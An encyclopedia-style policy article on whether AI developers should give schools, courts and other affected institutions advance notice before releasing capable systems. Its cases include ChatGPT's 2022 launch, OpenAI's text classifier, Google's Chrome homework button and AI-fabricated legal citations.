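# Advance notice to affected institutions before releasing capable AI systems

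## What advance notice is and who could be told

Advance notice, in artificial intelligence (AI), is information about a coming release that a developer gives to an institution before the public has it. Affected institutions have the most reason to want it. These are organisations whose work the release will disrupt, whether or not they buy anything from the developer. A school is affected when a chatbot can write its pupils' essays, and a bank is affected when a program can imitate a customer's voice. Developers have no settled practice for warning these institutions, and some have had weeks to prepare while others have had no notice.

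New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the United States, got no advance notice when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They learned of it when their pupils did. The city blocked the site soon after students and teachers began using it, and Education Week (2023) reported that Los Angeles and other large districts did the same. In May 2023 the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed course in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023), that attributed the early reaction to "knee-jerk fear".

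In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave some fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had no plans to offer it to the public.

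Goodwill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A software company can run such a model over its own code and fix the problems it finds, but it is much less clear what a school superintendent would have done with a month's early access to ChatGPT.

### Notice, early access and staged release

Advance notice means telling an institution about a system before its public release, while early access means letting the institution use the system before then, as the Glasswing partners did. If OpenAI had written to New York's schools in October 2022 to describe what a chatbot could do with a homework assignment, that would have been notice without early access. A recipient is anyone who gets notice or access, and the lead time is the number of days between the notice and the public release. A developer can also ask recipients to accept an embargo, an agreement to keep the information secret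 until a set date or event.

Staged release means giving a system to successively larger groups instead of to everyone at once. Developers have also released a system to everyone in stages, one version at a time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. This kind of staging gives anyone who is paying attention time to prepare, whereas advance notice gives that time only to selected recipients.

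In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation on how AI researchers share risky work, Shevlane borrows the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's term "knowledge-control regime" for any arrangement that assigns entitlements and burdens over knowledge, such as patents or military classification. Advance notice under embargo fits this description because recipients gain knowledge but must keep it secret, while institutions not on the notification list have no claim to be told.

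### What a developer has to decide

The choice between releasing and withholding a system involves several smaller choices. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, separated what a developer releases from when and to whom. They were writing about machine-made video, audio and text, but a developer planning advance notice also has to decide what to disclose, when and to whom, and whether to do so in secret.

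They advised disclosing a risk both to the groups it might harm and to the groups that can reduce the harm, which are often different organisations. In a voice-cloning scam, for example, a criminal copies a relative's voice and calls the victim from what looks like the relative's number. Warning the public has some value, but telephone companies are the ones who could make numbers harder to fake, so a developer with time to warn only one group might do better to warn them. A developer who doesn't know whom to warn needs a coordinator, a neutral body that passes warnings from those who discover a problem to those who must act on it. Computer security already has such bodies, and some proposals would give a government that role for AI.

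Advance notice can range from the bare fact that a new system is coming, to a description of what it can do, to access to the system itself. A school that knows only that a new model will arrive in March can schedule a staff meeting. With a description, it can start to rewrite its homework rules, and with access, it can test its own essay questions on the model. More useful notice can also do more harm if it reaches people who would misuse it. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that draws people towards a dangerous idea they might not have had, and a detailed warning to thousands of bank employees would carry some of that hazard.

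Similar worries came up at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), where participants favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also noted that a developer that describes a danger before anyone has a fix may face lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and so has a reason to say nothing. They suggested legal protection for those who speak up early.

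The length of the lead time depends partly on what ends it. Ovadya and Whittlestone list release on a fixed date, release after an outside event (such as someone else building the same thing), and reviews every couple of months to check whether defences have caught up. Only a fixed date gives recipients something to plan around, since a trigger such as a competitor's announcement could end the lead time at any moment.

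Warning institutions privately gives criminals fewer ideas, but Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that telephone companies and online platforms may not spend money on defences until the public is worried. With Mythos, Anthropic combined weeks of private use with a public announcement, while withholding the model from general release.

### Where the idea comes from

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell those who can fix it before they tell the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed that AI researchers adopt this practice, along with bodies to coordinate it. They presented it as one of several options, and cautioned that they had not checked how well such practices work in the fields they come from.

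Aviv Ovadya went further in 2023. He had served on the "red team" for OpenAI's GPT-4, a group that attacks a system before launch to find out where it fails. In *Wired*, he argued that developers should bring in experts from the affected fields before a release, which he called "violet teaming". He explained why in a Marketplace interview, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*. Red teams try to break a system and blue teams defend it, but he said GPT-4 could damage things outside itself, such as public institutions and people's trust in what they read, and repairs to the chatbot would not protect those. He wanted people who build defences to get the technology first, as far as possible, so they could use it to make tools such as fraud detectors for incoming text. He thought developers were unlikely to slow down because the economic incentives ran the other way.

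Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, soon made the term part of a wider framework that combines adversarial testing with the design of safety measures. Ovadya, though, described a narrower proposal to Marketplace, in which people who can build something with a system get early access to it. This would leave out many of the institutions a release will disrupt, since most teachers and judges will not build tools such as fraud detectors.

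He also didn't want to leave the decisions to companies, or to settle the matter by giving everyone access at once. He suggested that citizens' assemblies, which are randomly chosen panels of ordinary people, decide what limits to place on a technology. That could work for general rules about who gets warned, but it is hard to see an assembly deliberating over a particular release that is still under embargo.

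*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is about what the affected institutions would do with the extra time. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and how far it has spread. It compares this to climate policy, which involves both cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

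Their account follows a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a dangerous way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three links. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues class as avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails and let fewer people open the files, which is defence. And it can plant false documents on its servers so that whatever the thief steals is worth less, which is a remedy. To find such measures and put them in place, a society repeats three steps:

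1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Look for possible responses and judge which are worth having.
3. Put those into effect and measure whether they work.

They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. Early information helps with the first step by making forecasts more accurate, and it leaves more time for the later steps. They give the example of DARPA and ARPA-H, two American government research agencies that invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. The later steps can take very long, as with smoking, where society needed decades to act after the dangers were widely understood.

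Bernardi and colleagues end with nine recommendations. One is that AI companies should use staged release for their most advanced systems, because it gives society more time to adapt. Others are that companies should report their development plans and deployment risks, and that governments should encourage companies to provide AI systems for defence while the best systems are still ahead of the widely available ones. Bernardi and colleagues neither recommend nor argue against developers privately telling a particular school system, court or bank what is about to arrive. An institution that doesn't follow AI news can easily miss a staged release, whereas a private warning would reach it directly.

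There is little evidence that any of this works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), who work in the same tradition as Bernardi, raise the possible objection that companies' use of the word "resilience" can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who must then adjust. Private warnings could be misused in the same way. A developer could send one, release on schedule, and blame the recipient for not preparing if something went wrong.

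### Why a warning could help at all

A warning helps only if the recipient can act on it and has enough time to do so. A bank that learns anyone can copy a voice can stop accepting voices as proof of identity. But a teacher who learns that a chatbot will write passable essays may have no authority to change the state examination that requires them.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the part about time, at least for software, as a race between an attacker and a defender over the same flaw. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build a working exploit. The defender has to detect it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one stage per round and succeeds with a probability that depends on how good its AI is, except that shipping a tested patch always works. In every round in which the attacker uses the exploit,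 the defender suffers damage of *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage when nobody has the patch and *c* is the share of users who do. That share is zero until the patch ships and then rises at a fixed rate.

In an invented example where every uncertain stage succeeds half the time, the attacker needs four rounds on average to have an exploit ready, and the defender needs seven to ship a fix. If both sides have a perfect model, the attacker needs two rounds and the defender four, so the defender still loses. If only the defender has one, both take about four rounds.

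Landolt and colleagues' central result is that the defender's prospects depend on the gap between its capabilities and the attacker's. Giving both sides the same model at once creates no gap, and neither does withholding it from both. The developer then has to weigh the benefit of a longer head start for defenders against what it loses by delaying the public release. Releasing to defenders first was the best option across the range of capabilities they tried, but they got those figures by polling language models instead of human experts, so the result is only as reliable as the models' guesses.

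The model also includes a favourable case, in which the recipient gets a tool that does much of the repair. In 2022, pupils could use the chatbot from the first day, without the series of stages an attacker goes through, while schools changed their rules by the school year. Bellwether (2026), which writes on American education, was still complaining in June 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered schools a compelling vision of how to adapt.

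### Four questions to ask of each case

A developer may not know whom its system will affect. Solaiman observes that developers probably understand their own system best, but that judging its effects takes a mix of expertise that one organisation rarely has. Identifying the affected parties was easier for Anthropic with Mythos, which was finding flaws in particular programs with known maintainers. It is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, which affects almost every kind of work.

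Even strong recipients can struggle to act in the time that advance notice gives them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck.

A leak happens when embargoed information or a restricted system reaches people who were not meant to have it. Solaiman records that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began a staged release. According to Bernardi and colleagues, Meta's language model Llama appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. Solaiman still thinks restricted access is worth having, because it adds a barrier even when a developer cannot see who is sharing a password.

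Advance notice can amount to favouritism, because it gives those told first an unearned advantage over those told later or never. Anthropic conceded in June that its first group had included too few organisations from fields such as power, water and healthcare. It added about 150 more, and estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need tools of this strength. Telling more organisations is fairer, but it also makes a leak more likely.

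## ChatGPT and schools, 2022–23

OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge on 30 November 2022. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2022) described a "research preview", asked users to report problems and listed known faults. The model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, changed its answer when a user rephrased the question, padded its replies and occasionally went along with harmful requests. These were all ways the chatbot could fail its users. The post did not mention schools, where ChatGPT caused problems when it worked well.

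Several accounts of ChatGPT's launch, collected by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), suggest that OpenAI expected little from it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced ChatGPT as an "early demo". According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes, Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of products for particular fields. They revived it in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of the staff had been "that enamored" by it.

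According to another account that Willison has reproduced, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise it had happened. Some who knew started a betting pool on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. One employee said the highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

### The blocks and New York's reversal

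The Los Angeles school district, the second-largest in the United States, banned ChatGPT in December 2022, according to Tech Policy Press. Seattle's district blocked it on school devices the same month. A spokesman told GeekWire that the district required original work from its students and blocked other "cheating tools".

New York City's education department confirmed its own block on 3 January 2023, 34 days after ChatGPT's release. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, a spokesperson said the department was worried about harm to learning and unsafe or inaccurate content, and thought that quick answers did not build critical thinking. The block covered only the department's devices and networks, so a pupil with a phone could still use the chatbot. Schools could request access to study the technology.

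Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that the block was counterproductive and that people had said the same things about Google 15 or 20 years earlier. He wanted teachers to assign work worth doing and stop drilling students in formulaic essays. He thought ChatGPT threatened schools that had taught students to chase grades.

More districts followed. Baltimore had blocked ChatGPT by the time of Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, a survey of other large districts' responses, and Oakland blocked it too. Their reasons differed. Fairfax County in Virginia relied on a federal law about children's internet use, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, while Austin in Texas cited cheating and child safety. In Clifton, New Jersey, the superintendent, Danny Robertozzi, banned ChatGPT at once. He later told the education magazine Edutopia (2023)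 that he had thought, "This will be the end of education as we know it." By the spring his teachers and students were asking for the tools, and he allowed a handful of them.

New York reversed course on 18 May, 135 days after confirming the block. Banks said the city had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, so schools could request access to it. He thought the initial caution was justified, but said fear had obscured what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. In the meantime his staff had talked to technology companies and, more importantly in his view, to the city's own teachers, some of whom were already using the chatbot. At a middle school in Queens, pupils asked it questions and then checked its answers, and teachers tried it for lesson plans and marking.

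New York's change of mind thus owed much to people who had used ChatGPT in classrooms. If the city lacked that experience in January, early access for a few dozen teachers would probably have helped it more than a letter to the chancellor.

It isn't clear how complete the reversal was. *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) reported that the department had not answered when Education Week asked whether some restriction would remain. On 4 October, more than ten months after ChatGPT's release, the city announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*). Los Angeles had also changed its position by then.

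### OpenAI's text classifier

On 31 January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI gave teachers a tool for spotting machine-written text. The company had fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, to label new text as likely or unlikely to be AI-written. Fortune (2023) reported that the tool followed weeks of discussion in schools and colleges about cheating. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making its systems safer, warned that the tool would sometimes be wrong.

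OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the company's classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through such a tool, and a chatbot wrote 200 of them. The classifier flags 52 of those 200 and misses 148, and it also flags 72 of the 800 honest essays. A teacher who acted on every flag would accuse more innocent pupils than guilty ones, as would happen whenever a chatbot had written less than about a quarter of the essays. OpenAI measured the classifier's rates on a "challenge set" of English texts, so the results on ordinary homework may have differed.

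OpenAI warned against using its classifier for AI-written text as the main basis for a decision. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and a pupil could evade it by editing ChatGPT's output. OpenAI withdrew it by 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy, less than six months after releasing it.

Ovadya's proposal that people who build defences should get a system first would probably have done little to help schools detect text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI had full access to ChatGPT, and its classifier was still too weak for a school to rely on. An outside group with a few weeks of early access would probably not have built a better one, and schools would have received an equally poor tool a little sooner.

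OpenAI announced the classifier alongside its first efforts to hear from schools, which came only four weeks after New York's block began. It offered a preliminary guide to ChatGPT for educators and a feedback form, and said it was talking to American educators about what they were seeing in their classrooms. It called direct contact with affected communities part of its mission.

### What OpenAI knew

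OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm well before it released ChatGPT. When its researchers introduced GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, they listed "fraudulent academic essay writing" among its possible misuses, along with spam, phishing and abuse of legal processes. They reasoned that many such schemes need a person who can write well, and that a model that writes well removes that limit. They also expected more misuse as models became easier to use, and predicted that models would eventually become reliable enough to interest malicious users.

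They then looked for misuse by professional wrongdoers, monitoring online forums where people discussed fraud, malware and disinformation, and asking threat analysts about state-backed groups. They found few experiments with language models and no successful use. This search would not have detected students using the models to write school essays.

ChatGPT's popularity surprised the people who built it. In MIT Technology Review interviews that Willison quotes, John Schulman, one of its developers, said he had expected it to gain a following but not to become mainstream. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal said that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to others. Someone who expects 100,000 users worldwide has little reason to warn schools. For comparison, New York City alone has about 600,000 public school pupils up to eighth grade.

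OpenAI could hardly have given a date either, since it settled on the launch only in November.

At any time after 2020, OpenAI could have told education departments that software would probably soon write passable school essays, without giving a date or a forecast of users. It had in effect already said so publicly, in a long technical paper that few superintendents would have read. Sending the same paragraph to people who set examinations would have required no embargo and favoured no one, because the information was already public. It is less clear that anyone would have acted on it. A warning that names a kind of harm without a date is easy to put off, especially when the product doesn't yet exist.

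### Ninety days' notice, and thirty

Ninety days' notice of ChatGPT's release would have reached schools on 1 September 2022, at about the start of the American school year, and thirty days' notice on 31 October.

OpenAI probably had no release to announce thirty or ninety days before it launched ChatGPT. If Forbes has the order of events right, the company shelved the chatbot during the autumn and decided in November to launch it. It could have given schools that much notice only by delaying the launch. If it had decided on 15 November, for example, thirty days' notice would have moved the release to 15 December, and ninety days' notice to 13 February 2023. Forbes reports that the boom in rival tools was one reason for the launch, so OpenAI would have been reluctant to wait.

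But if OpenAI had set the release date in the summer and told schools what the chatbot could do, an ordinary secondary school might have managed the following.

| | Notice on 31 October (30 days) | Notice on 1 September (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment rules | Tell pupils before the end-of-term essays whether they may use a chatbot | Put the rule in the year's course outlines and shift marks from homework to classwork |
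| Staff briefing | One meeting, or a circular with sample essays | A session early in the year and a second one after teachers have tried examples |
| Exams and essays | Move a December essay into the classroom, on paper | Redesign the school's own midyear exams and add oral questions |
| Out of reach | State examinations, pupils' phones, reliable detection | The same, and thorough training for most teachers |

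These are guesses about a typical school, and a small one with a determined head could do more. The extra sixty days matter mainly because they fall early in the school year. On 1 September many teachers have not yet told their classes how they will mark the year's work, and by 31 October most have. Ninety days' notice of a June release would arrive in March, when little of the school year is left to redesign.

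The last row covers much of what worried schools in 2022. The state bodies that set examinations would need much longer than ninety days to change them, and no amount of notice would have stopped pupils from using ChatGPT on their own phones. Schools hardly needed notice to block the site, since Los Angeles and Seattle did so without any within about a month of its release.

The letter would have described an early demo that had not impressed the staff writing it, and a superintendent with more urgent problems, such as a bus shortage, could reasonably have set it aside. A demonstration would have been harder to ignore. OpenAI could perhaps have arranged one by 1 September, because the model underlying ChatGPT had finished training early in 2022. The company would still have had to choose among thousands of school districts, and telling more of them would have made the news leak sooner.

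### How fast schools adapted

RAND, an American research organisation, began asking school districts about AI training in autumn 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. For *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (2024), Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 231 districts and 1,020 teachers. They found that 18% of the teachers used AI for teaching and another 15% had tried it at least once.

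At that point 23% of districts had trained teachers in using AI, and another 37% planned to by the end of the school year in summer 2024, which would have brought the total to 60%. When RAND surveyed about 300 districts that autumn, 48% had done so, according to eSchool News' *More districts eye AI training for teachers*. The second survey used a new sample, but it looks as though many districts' plans were delayed.

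Banerji (2025), in *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI*, reported RAND's projection that nearly three-quarters of districts would have trained teachers on AI by autumn 2025 if they kept to their plans. Districts had fallen short of their previous plans, so the true figure may well have been lower.

The newest figures, reported by Heubeck (2026) in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, come from Education Week's research centre, which surveys teachers instead of districts. The share of teachers with no training in AI fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% in the winter of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Only 9% reported ongoing training.

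At this pace, ninety days is a small head start. The share of districts that had trained teachers rose by 25 percentage points in the year between the two RAND surveys, or about two points a month. If notice had moved the whole process forward by ninety days, about 29% of districts would have trained teachers by autumn 2023, instead of 23%. Thirty days would have added about two points. This estimate is crude, since districts may not have started earlier just because they knew earlier.

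Lack of warning was only part of the problem. RAND interviewed 14 district leaders in 2024, and half had struggled to find trainers who understood AI in education. Eleven put together their own courses, which they had to fit around other demands on teachers' time. RAND also found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. Equal notice to every district would probably have helped the richer ones more, because they had the staff to use it.

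Training is an imperfect measure of whether a school could cope with AI-written homework. The leaders Diliberti and colleagues interviewed said they had focused on getting teachers to use AI and spent less effort on rules for students. A school can also change its homework rules without training anyone.

Rules also came slowly. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* reports that in spring 2025 only 45% of principals told RAND their school or district had a policy on AI, and 34% of teachers reported one on AI and academic honesty. More than 80% of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

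### Did cheating rise?

RAND found that the share of high school students who used AI for homework rose from 49% in May 2025 to 63% in December, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. Among middle school students it rose from 30% to 46%. These figures don't measure cheating, because they include students who ask a chatbot to explain photosynthesis as well as those who hand in an essay it wrote.

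Most students told RAND that using AI to brainstorm or look up facts was not cheating, but they viewed getting answers from it differently. Only 9% of middle school students and 7% of high school students said their schools permitted AI for homework, and only about one in three knew of any schoolwide rule. Schools have therefore neither allowed nor forbidden much of this use, and two researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to count the same student as cheating.

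These surveys cannot show whether ChatGPT increased cheating because they include no comparable figures from before November 2022. Some pupils who now use a chatbot may previously have copied from a friend or a website. There is also little good research on the wider effects. Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, which studies school policy, reviewed more than 1,100 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 that evaluated its effect on students or teachers.

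Because nobody knows how much cheating increased, it is harder to argue that notice would have prevented a surge. Other harms are easier to see. In RAND's 2025 survey, half of students worried about being falsely accused of using AI to cheat. That fear is understandable, since OpenAI's own detector mislabelled human writing as AI-written 9% of the time. Earlier rules on how students could use AI, and on what evidence teachers needed before accusing them, might have prevented some of this worry.

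### Google's "homework help" button

On 2 September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, Google added a "homework help" button to its Chrome browser. The button appeared in the address bar when a student opened certain course websites, including during quizzes. Pressing it started Google Lens, which reads what is on the screen and could suggest an answer.

Nobody in education seems to have had advance notice. In The Washington Post's *Teachers got mad about a cheat button in Chrome* (2025), Eamon Costello of Dublin City University complained that companies were injecting AI into education "without warning, without testing and without consultation". Ian Linkletter, a librarian in British Columbia who had alerted the newspaper, accused Google of undermining academic integrity by pushing AI at students during exams. Other educators objected that students might mistake the Chrome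 button for an official part of the course, and that it could send material from a private course site to Google. Google replied that it stored the data only temporarily and did not train its AI on it.

Universities found out about the button and warned their staff. The University of Alabama's *Known Issue* notice told lecturers that the button was part of the browser and that the university did not control it. Emory University's *What is Google's “Homework Help”?* (2025) explained that the new label appeared when a student was logged in to Chrome with a Google account and the browser detected a course on Canvas, a widely used teaching website. Emory called Google's documentation "unhelpful and incomplete" as of 9 September, a week after the button appeared.

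Schools could switch Google Lens off only for students logged in to Chrome with a school Google account, so they could not block it for most university students, who use their own computers. The University of Missouri System's *Information and guidance on Chrome Homework Help* told lecturers to hold classroom tests in a locked-down browser, and for online tests offered screen-recording software as an alternative. The software's makers had meanwhile added a feature that detects the Homework Help button and pauses the test.

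Google paused the button several days after the Washington Post's columnist asked about it, but did not promise to keep it off. It called the button a test of an easier way to reach Lens, and said students valued such tools. D2L, which makes course software, passed on a message in which Google said the pause would let it take feedback into account and gave a link for complaints. The University of California, Berkeley, noted on 19 September that students could still start Lens without the button and get the same help, according to *Google's Cheat Button Is Not Gone After All* in The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter on academic dishonesty.

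OpenAI could say in 2022 that it had not foreseen how many pupils would use ChatGPT. That defence was much harder for Google to make, because it had named a browser button after homework and its browser recognised course sites and showed the button there.

Giving notice would also have been far easier. Instructure, which makes Canvas, serves half of college students and a third of schoolchildren in the United States and Canada. Google could have reached a large part of those affected by writing to Instructure, D2L and a few of their competitors, which could have passed the warning on. With two weeks' notice, lecturers could have moved a quiz into a locked-down browser or into the classroom. Instructure said that makers of classroom software had already been asking Google to help stop students from cheating with its AI, so Google would already have had contacts to notify.

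Consultation might have worked even better. Google paused the button within days of facing complaints, which suggests it would have lost little by hearing them in August.

### Schools and new models in 2026

The country's two largest school districts have since gone back to restricting AI. On 1 September 2026 Los Angeles announced that it was blocking all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets, which surprised its school board and parents (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The next day New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year ban on AI tools for pupils up to the eighth grade, with limited use in high schools. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children (News 12, 2026, *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI*).

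*A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) traces these bans to campaigns by parents, community members and teachers who worried about data, children's well-being and whether AI improves learning. The 2022–23 bans, by contrast, were a reaction to a new model. New York delayed its guidance for months after a public backlash, then published it eight days before term, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The city's schools thus had about a week to prepare for a policy that left many details open.

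Elsewhere, students have adopted AI faster than schools have set policies for it. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that four in five American students used AI for schoolwork and half of schools had no policy on it. Parents are less hostile to AI than the bans suggest. *Survey* (Rubin, November 2026) reported that 77% of parents in a national poll wanted schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively.

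The developers have done little to close the gap. Bellwether's *The Leading Indicator* (2026) found that two of Anthropic's published policy frameworks mentioned schools only in lists of critical infrastructure to protect from biological or computer attacks. The newsletter also argued that many adults in education still judged AI by a free tool they had tried more than a year earlier. It advised schools to follow what the strongest models can do and to design assignments assuming that pupils already have them.

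Schools can follow that advice without waiting for a developer to notify them. They would still need to know what pupils are using now, and New York's officials have admitted they have little hard data on that. When they announced the ban, they said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs that city schools already used, but did not name them.

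## Courts and hiring platforms

Courts and freelance hiring websites had no more warning of ChatGPT than schools did. Both relied on writing that took some effort to produce. A lawyer who cited a case had usually read it, and a worker who sent a tailored cover letter had usually read the job description. ChatGPT removed much of that effort. A developer could have warned the large freelance websites with a few emails, because only a handful of companies run them. Courts would have been harder to warn, because the United States has a federal court system and fifty state systems with their own rules.

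### Invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the passenger's filings included court decisions that the chatbot had made up. A federal court in New York ruled on the fabricated decisions on 22 June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of rulings on such errors, lists ten pieces of fabricated case law in that case.

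Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, tracks cases of AI-generated fake content in legal filings, including only those in which a court has ruled or someone has faced discipline. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put his total at 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 in late December, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) at 1,545 by 4 June 2026. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on 12 October, 1,492 of them American.

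The list therefore grew by fewer than three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day in 2026. Growth does not seem to have sped up during 2026, though the pace also depends on how quickly Charlotin hears of new rulings. The list must undercount invented citations, since some go unnoticed and some judges deal with them without a written ruling.

Advance notice might not have prevented many of these cases. OpenAI had already warned the public in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and *Mata* then became a well-known example of what happens to a lawyer who ignores this. Yet about 90% of the 712 decisions Bloomberg Law counted date from 2025, two years after *Mata*. A private letter to the courts in autumn 2022 would probably have done less than that ruling did, though nobody can say how many more lawyers would have made the mistake without the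 ruling.

Specialist legal research tools also hallucinate, even when they retrieve real documents before answering. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that they did so 17% to 33% of the time, so lawyers still have to look up every case.

People who go to court without a lawyer are harder to reach. They belong to no bar association that could pass on a warning, and many have never heard of *Mata*. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers listed abuse of legal processes among GPT-3's possible misuses, but asking a chatbot to help contest an eviction is not abuse. People without lawyers probably file many more AI-written papers now than in 2022, because a chatbot is much cheaper than a lawyer, but nobody seems to have measured the increase. An analysis of American cases from Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre that studies law and the internet, covered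 only lawyers. According to the analysis, its data went out of date almost at once because new cases kept arriving during the writing.

### Faked evidence

Invented citations are easy to expose because anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but faked recordings are harder. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that only 15 of 931 American judges surveyed (under 2%) had faced a dispute over a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person or event. However, the survey could count only the fakes that somebody questioned.

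*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which a person was indicted in a Texas federal court based on fabricated audiovisual material that a confidential informant had given the government. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The fabrication became public in court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice, and the people who write the rules of evidence learned of it because one judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, so the case shows that a fake can lead to an indictment but gives little indication of how often AI is the cause.

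Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfake technology exists but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could make it harder for American courts to tell whether evidence is genuine. By then, the federal courts' rule-writers had been studying the subject for three years. The warning may still influence judges who doubt that the problem is serious, but it came too late to count as advance notice.

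### Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The rule covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly cover someone who offers the system's output without an expert, such as an officer who ran a face-recognition search without knowing how the software works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

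The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 test to such output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers, drafts such changes, and the Standing Committee decides whether they go further. The dates in the table come from the National Law Review, the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Advisory Committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) and its report to the Standing Committee, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

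| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2023 | The evidence committee starts to study AI |
| November 2024 | A proposal for Rule 707 appears, with a separate one on authenticating evidence |
| Spring 2025 | The committee approves a draft of Rule 707 for public comment |
| 10 June 2025 | The Standing Committee agrees to publish it |
| 15 August 2025 | The comment period opens |
| 16 February 2026 | The comment period closes, after two hearings and more than 70 written comments |
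| 7 May 2026 | The evidence committee rewrites the draft and decides not to publish the new version yet |
| 3–4 June 2026 | The Standing Committee leaves the rule for revision and further study |

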